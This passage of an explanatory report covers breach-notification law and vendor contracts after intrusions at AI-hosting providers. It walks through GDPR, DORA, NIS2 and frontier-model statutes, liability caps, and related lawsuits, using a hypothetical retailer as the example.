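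Until the vendor has good evidence otherwise, Pellam should assume that the intruder copied everything it stored there and can use every credential it gave the vendor. If replacing its keys costs $500 in staff time and lost orders, and a thief could run up $20,500 in charges on the model key in 12 hours, then replacing the keys immediately is worthwhile when the chance of theft exceeds 500/20,500, or about 2.4%.

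In the meantime, Pellam can start listing the shoppers in its chats and drafting a notice. It should also search the chats for keys. Infobae reports that Notion searched affected users' messages on November 11 and revoked the keys to its own API that it found there.

### Notice when personal data is involved

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Pellam is the controller of its shoppers' data because it decides why and how to use that data. The vendor is a processor, which handles the data on Pellam's behalf. A processor must tell the controller about a personal-data breach "without undue delay", but the law sets no deadline in hours. The controller then normally has 72 hours to tell its regulator, but doesn't have to if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

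Under European Data Protection Board guidance, the controller's 72 hours to report a breach start when the processor informs it. The controller can send an incomplete report and add details later, so it doesn't have to wait for the vendor's final list. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. A year later, Cornelißen still gave the limit as 72 hours.

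The notification chain is longer when a vendor uses another vendor. Notion's business customers are typically the controllers of their employees' chats, which makes Notion a processor and Fireworks a sub-processor. A customer that first heard on November 9 would have had until November 12 to report the incident if its chats contained personal data. Cornelißen found no mention of reports to regulators in Notion's two notices, and cites users who said Notion did not automatically inform the members of affected workspaces, leaving that to the workspace's owner.

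These duties can apply to a host such as Fireworks even though it doesn't develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Even if the GDPR doesn't apply to the host directly, a European customer needs a contract that imposes similar duties on the host.

US states have their own laws. In California, a company that holds personal data for another must tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach. Since January 2026, the owner has normally had 30 days to tell the people affected, with extra time if it needs to establish the scope. Uber's notice is dated 28 days after it identified the drivers' data but 32 days after Fireworks' warning, so it matters which event starts the 30-day period. These laws cover listed kinds of personal data, such as driver's licence numbers, which a system prompt doesn't normally contain.

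### Rules for banks and cloud companies

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Under DORA, a firm must report a major computer incident to its regulator within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The firm must then file fuller reports within 72 hours and within a month.

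A bank has to report a break-in even if it happened at its AI vendor. DORA therefore requires the vendor's contract to include help during an incident, free or at a price set in advance. If the vendor supports an important function, it must also accept audits. EU authorities supervise some suppliers directly. Their first list, from November 2025, contained 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist AI host.

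Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, may bind the host itself. It covers medium-sized and larger cloud companies, which must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send details within 72 hours. For these companies, a malicious breach of stored data can count as significant even if none of the data is personal. Some AI-hosting services may not count as cloud computing, and each country applies the directive through its own law.

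### Laws on frontier model weights

Three newer laws deal with the weights of the most capable models. They identify these models partly by the number of calculations used in training:

| Law | Status in November 2026 | Developers covered | Deadline for reporting stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Five days, under a voluntary code |
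| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations | 15 days, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Broadly the same large developers | 72 hours, for broadly the same incidents |

The AI Act requires these developers to give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Developers can sign the code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers they are defending against, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download.

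California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan that covers how they protect unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of security. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to bring it close to SB 53, but kept a shorter reporting deadline.

None of these laws applies to a company merely because it hosts other firms' models. The AI Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so if Pellam trains it three times on 10 million tokens of support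 chats, Pellam uses about two millionths of the original computing power.

A developer that stores its weights with a host keeps its duties, so its contract has to require the host to protect the weights and report a theft. Without those terms, the host may have no duty under these three laws to do either.

### Theft of weights or prompts alone

If a thief took only Pellam's system prompt and an adapter that contains no personal details, the GDPR and state breach laws would not require a notice, and the frontier laws would not apply because the model is far too small. Pellam might hear about the theft only if NIS2 applied or its contract required notice.

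The gap is more worrying for a powerful unreleased model. Under California's SB 53, a developer whose weights were stolen might not have to report the theft until someone was hurt, when it would be too late to prepare. A signatory to the EU code would have to tell the EU's AI Office within five days.

Other rules sometimes require disclosure. A bank may have to report the theft of its fraud-detection model under DORA if the incident affects a critical service. A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Neither rule would help a small private company like Pellam.

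### What contracts leave with the customer

AWS takes responsibility for "security of the cloud", which includes the buildings and equipment, and leaves customers responsible for "security in the cloud", which includes deciding who can use their accounts. Under its standard customer agreement, customers are responsible for "all activities that occur under your account", except where AWS causes the problem by breaking the agreement. So if a thief runs models on Pellam's stolen key, Pellam owes the charges unless AWS was at fault or agrees to waive them.

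This division is harder to apply when a thief uses the vendor's credentials to enter a customer's system. In Uber's case, Fireworks failed to protect the credentials, but Uber had decided what those credentials could access. Uber is paying for credit monitoring and fraud assistance for affected drivers, according to Gil.

Contracts also limit what a customer can recover. AWS's standard cap is the amount the customer paid for the service involved in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 had a similar cap. Those terms let customers claim for indirect losses, such as lost profits, if OpenAI failed in its security duties, but the cap still applied unless there was gross negligence. Large customers can often negotiate a higher limit for data breaches, but Pellam probably can't.

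Suppose Pellam pays its vendor $1,000 a month and a breach costs it $50,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees, Pellam recovers at most $12,000 and bears at least $38,000 itself. Greig reports that Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers. If a breach exposed 10,000 customers like Pellam, their vendor would owe at most $120 million of their $500 million loss. The cap therefore weakens the vendor's financial reason to prevent a breach. Customers might recover even less, since a vendor may run out of money or close, as Zeabur did.

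A liability cap agreed between two companies doesn't bind the people whose data they lose. Under the GDPR, a shopper can claim compensation from Pellam, or from the vendor if the vendor broke its own duties as a processor. Pellam may then seek a share of the compensation from the vendor, but the cap could limit that claim.

Before signing, Pellam should ask for a fixed notice deadline, such as 48 hours, that covers keys, prompts and weights as well as personal data. This would cover much of what the law leaves out and put little burden on an honest vendor.

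### Lawsuits over SonicWall and Fireworks

Marquis, the banking-software company that blames SonicWall for its ransomware attack, faces more than 36 consumer class actions, according to Today's General Counsel. In February 2026, it sued SonicWall in Texas for gross negligence and misrepresentation. It is seeking damages and wants SonicWall to cover or share what it has to pay others. SC Media's *Marquis takes legal action against SonicWall over ransomware intrusion* reports that Marquis wants a jury trial.

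Marquis's choice of claims may help it get around contractual limits on liability. In Bradley's *Erin Illman Quoted in Dark Reading* (2026), Illman, a lawyer, explains that plaintiffs are trying theories such as misrepresentation, failure to warn and negligent design to do this. She expects courts may soon have to define "reasonable security" for companies that sell security products.

Marquis also has to show that the stolen backups led to its break-in. The initial explanation was an unpatched firewall. teiss reports that Marquis blamed SonicWall in January 2026 after finding that the firewall had been fully updated. SonicWall could use the changed explanation against Marquis, although investigators often revise early explanations. According to Rankiteo, a security blog, Marquis alleges that the backups contained unencrypted emergency login codes. If Marquis proves this, SonicWall's assurances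 about encrypted credentials could support the misrepresentation claim. SonicWall denies the allegations and plans to contest them.

No court appears to have published a ruling on the merits of the case, and no regulator appears to have penalized SonicWall over the theft. It is too early to expect a ruling or penalty over Fireworks, which published its fuller account only on November 9, 2026. The UK regulator fined LastPass more than three years after its break-in.

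If Notion is right about its contract, it may have a simpler claim against Fireworks than Marquis has against SonicWall. Notion could point to a specific promise not to keep its data and to files that Fireworks itself identified as stolen. It would still have to prove its losses, and a liability cap might limit what it could recover.
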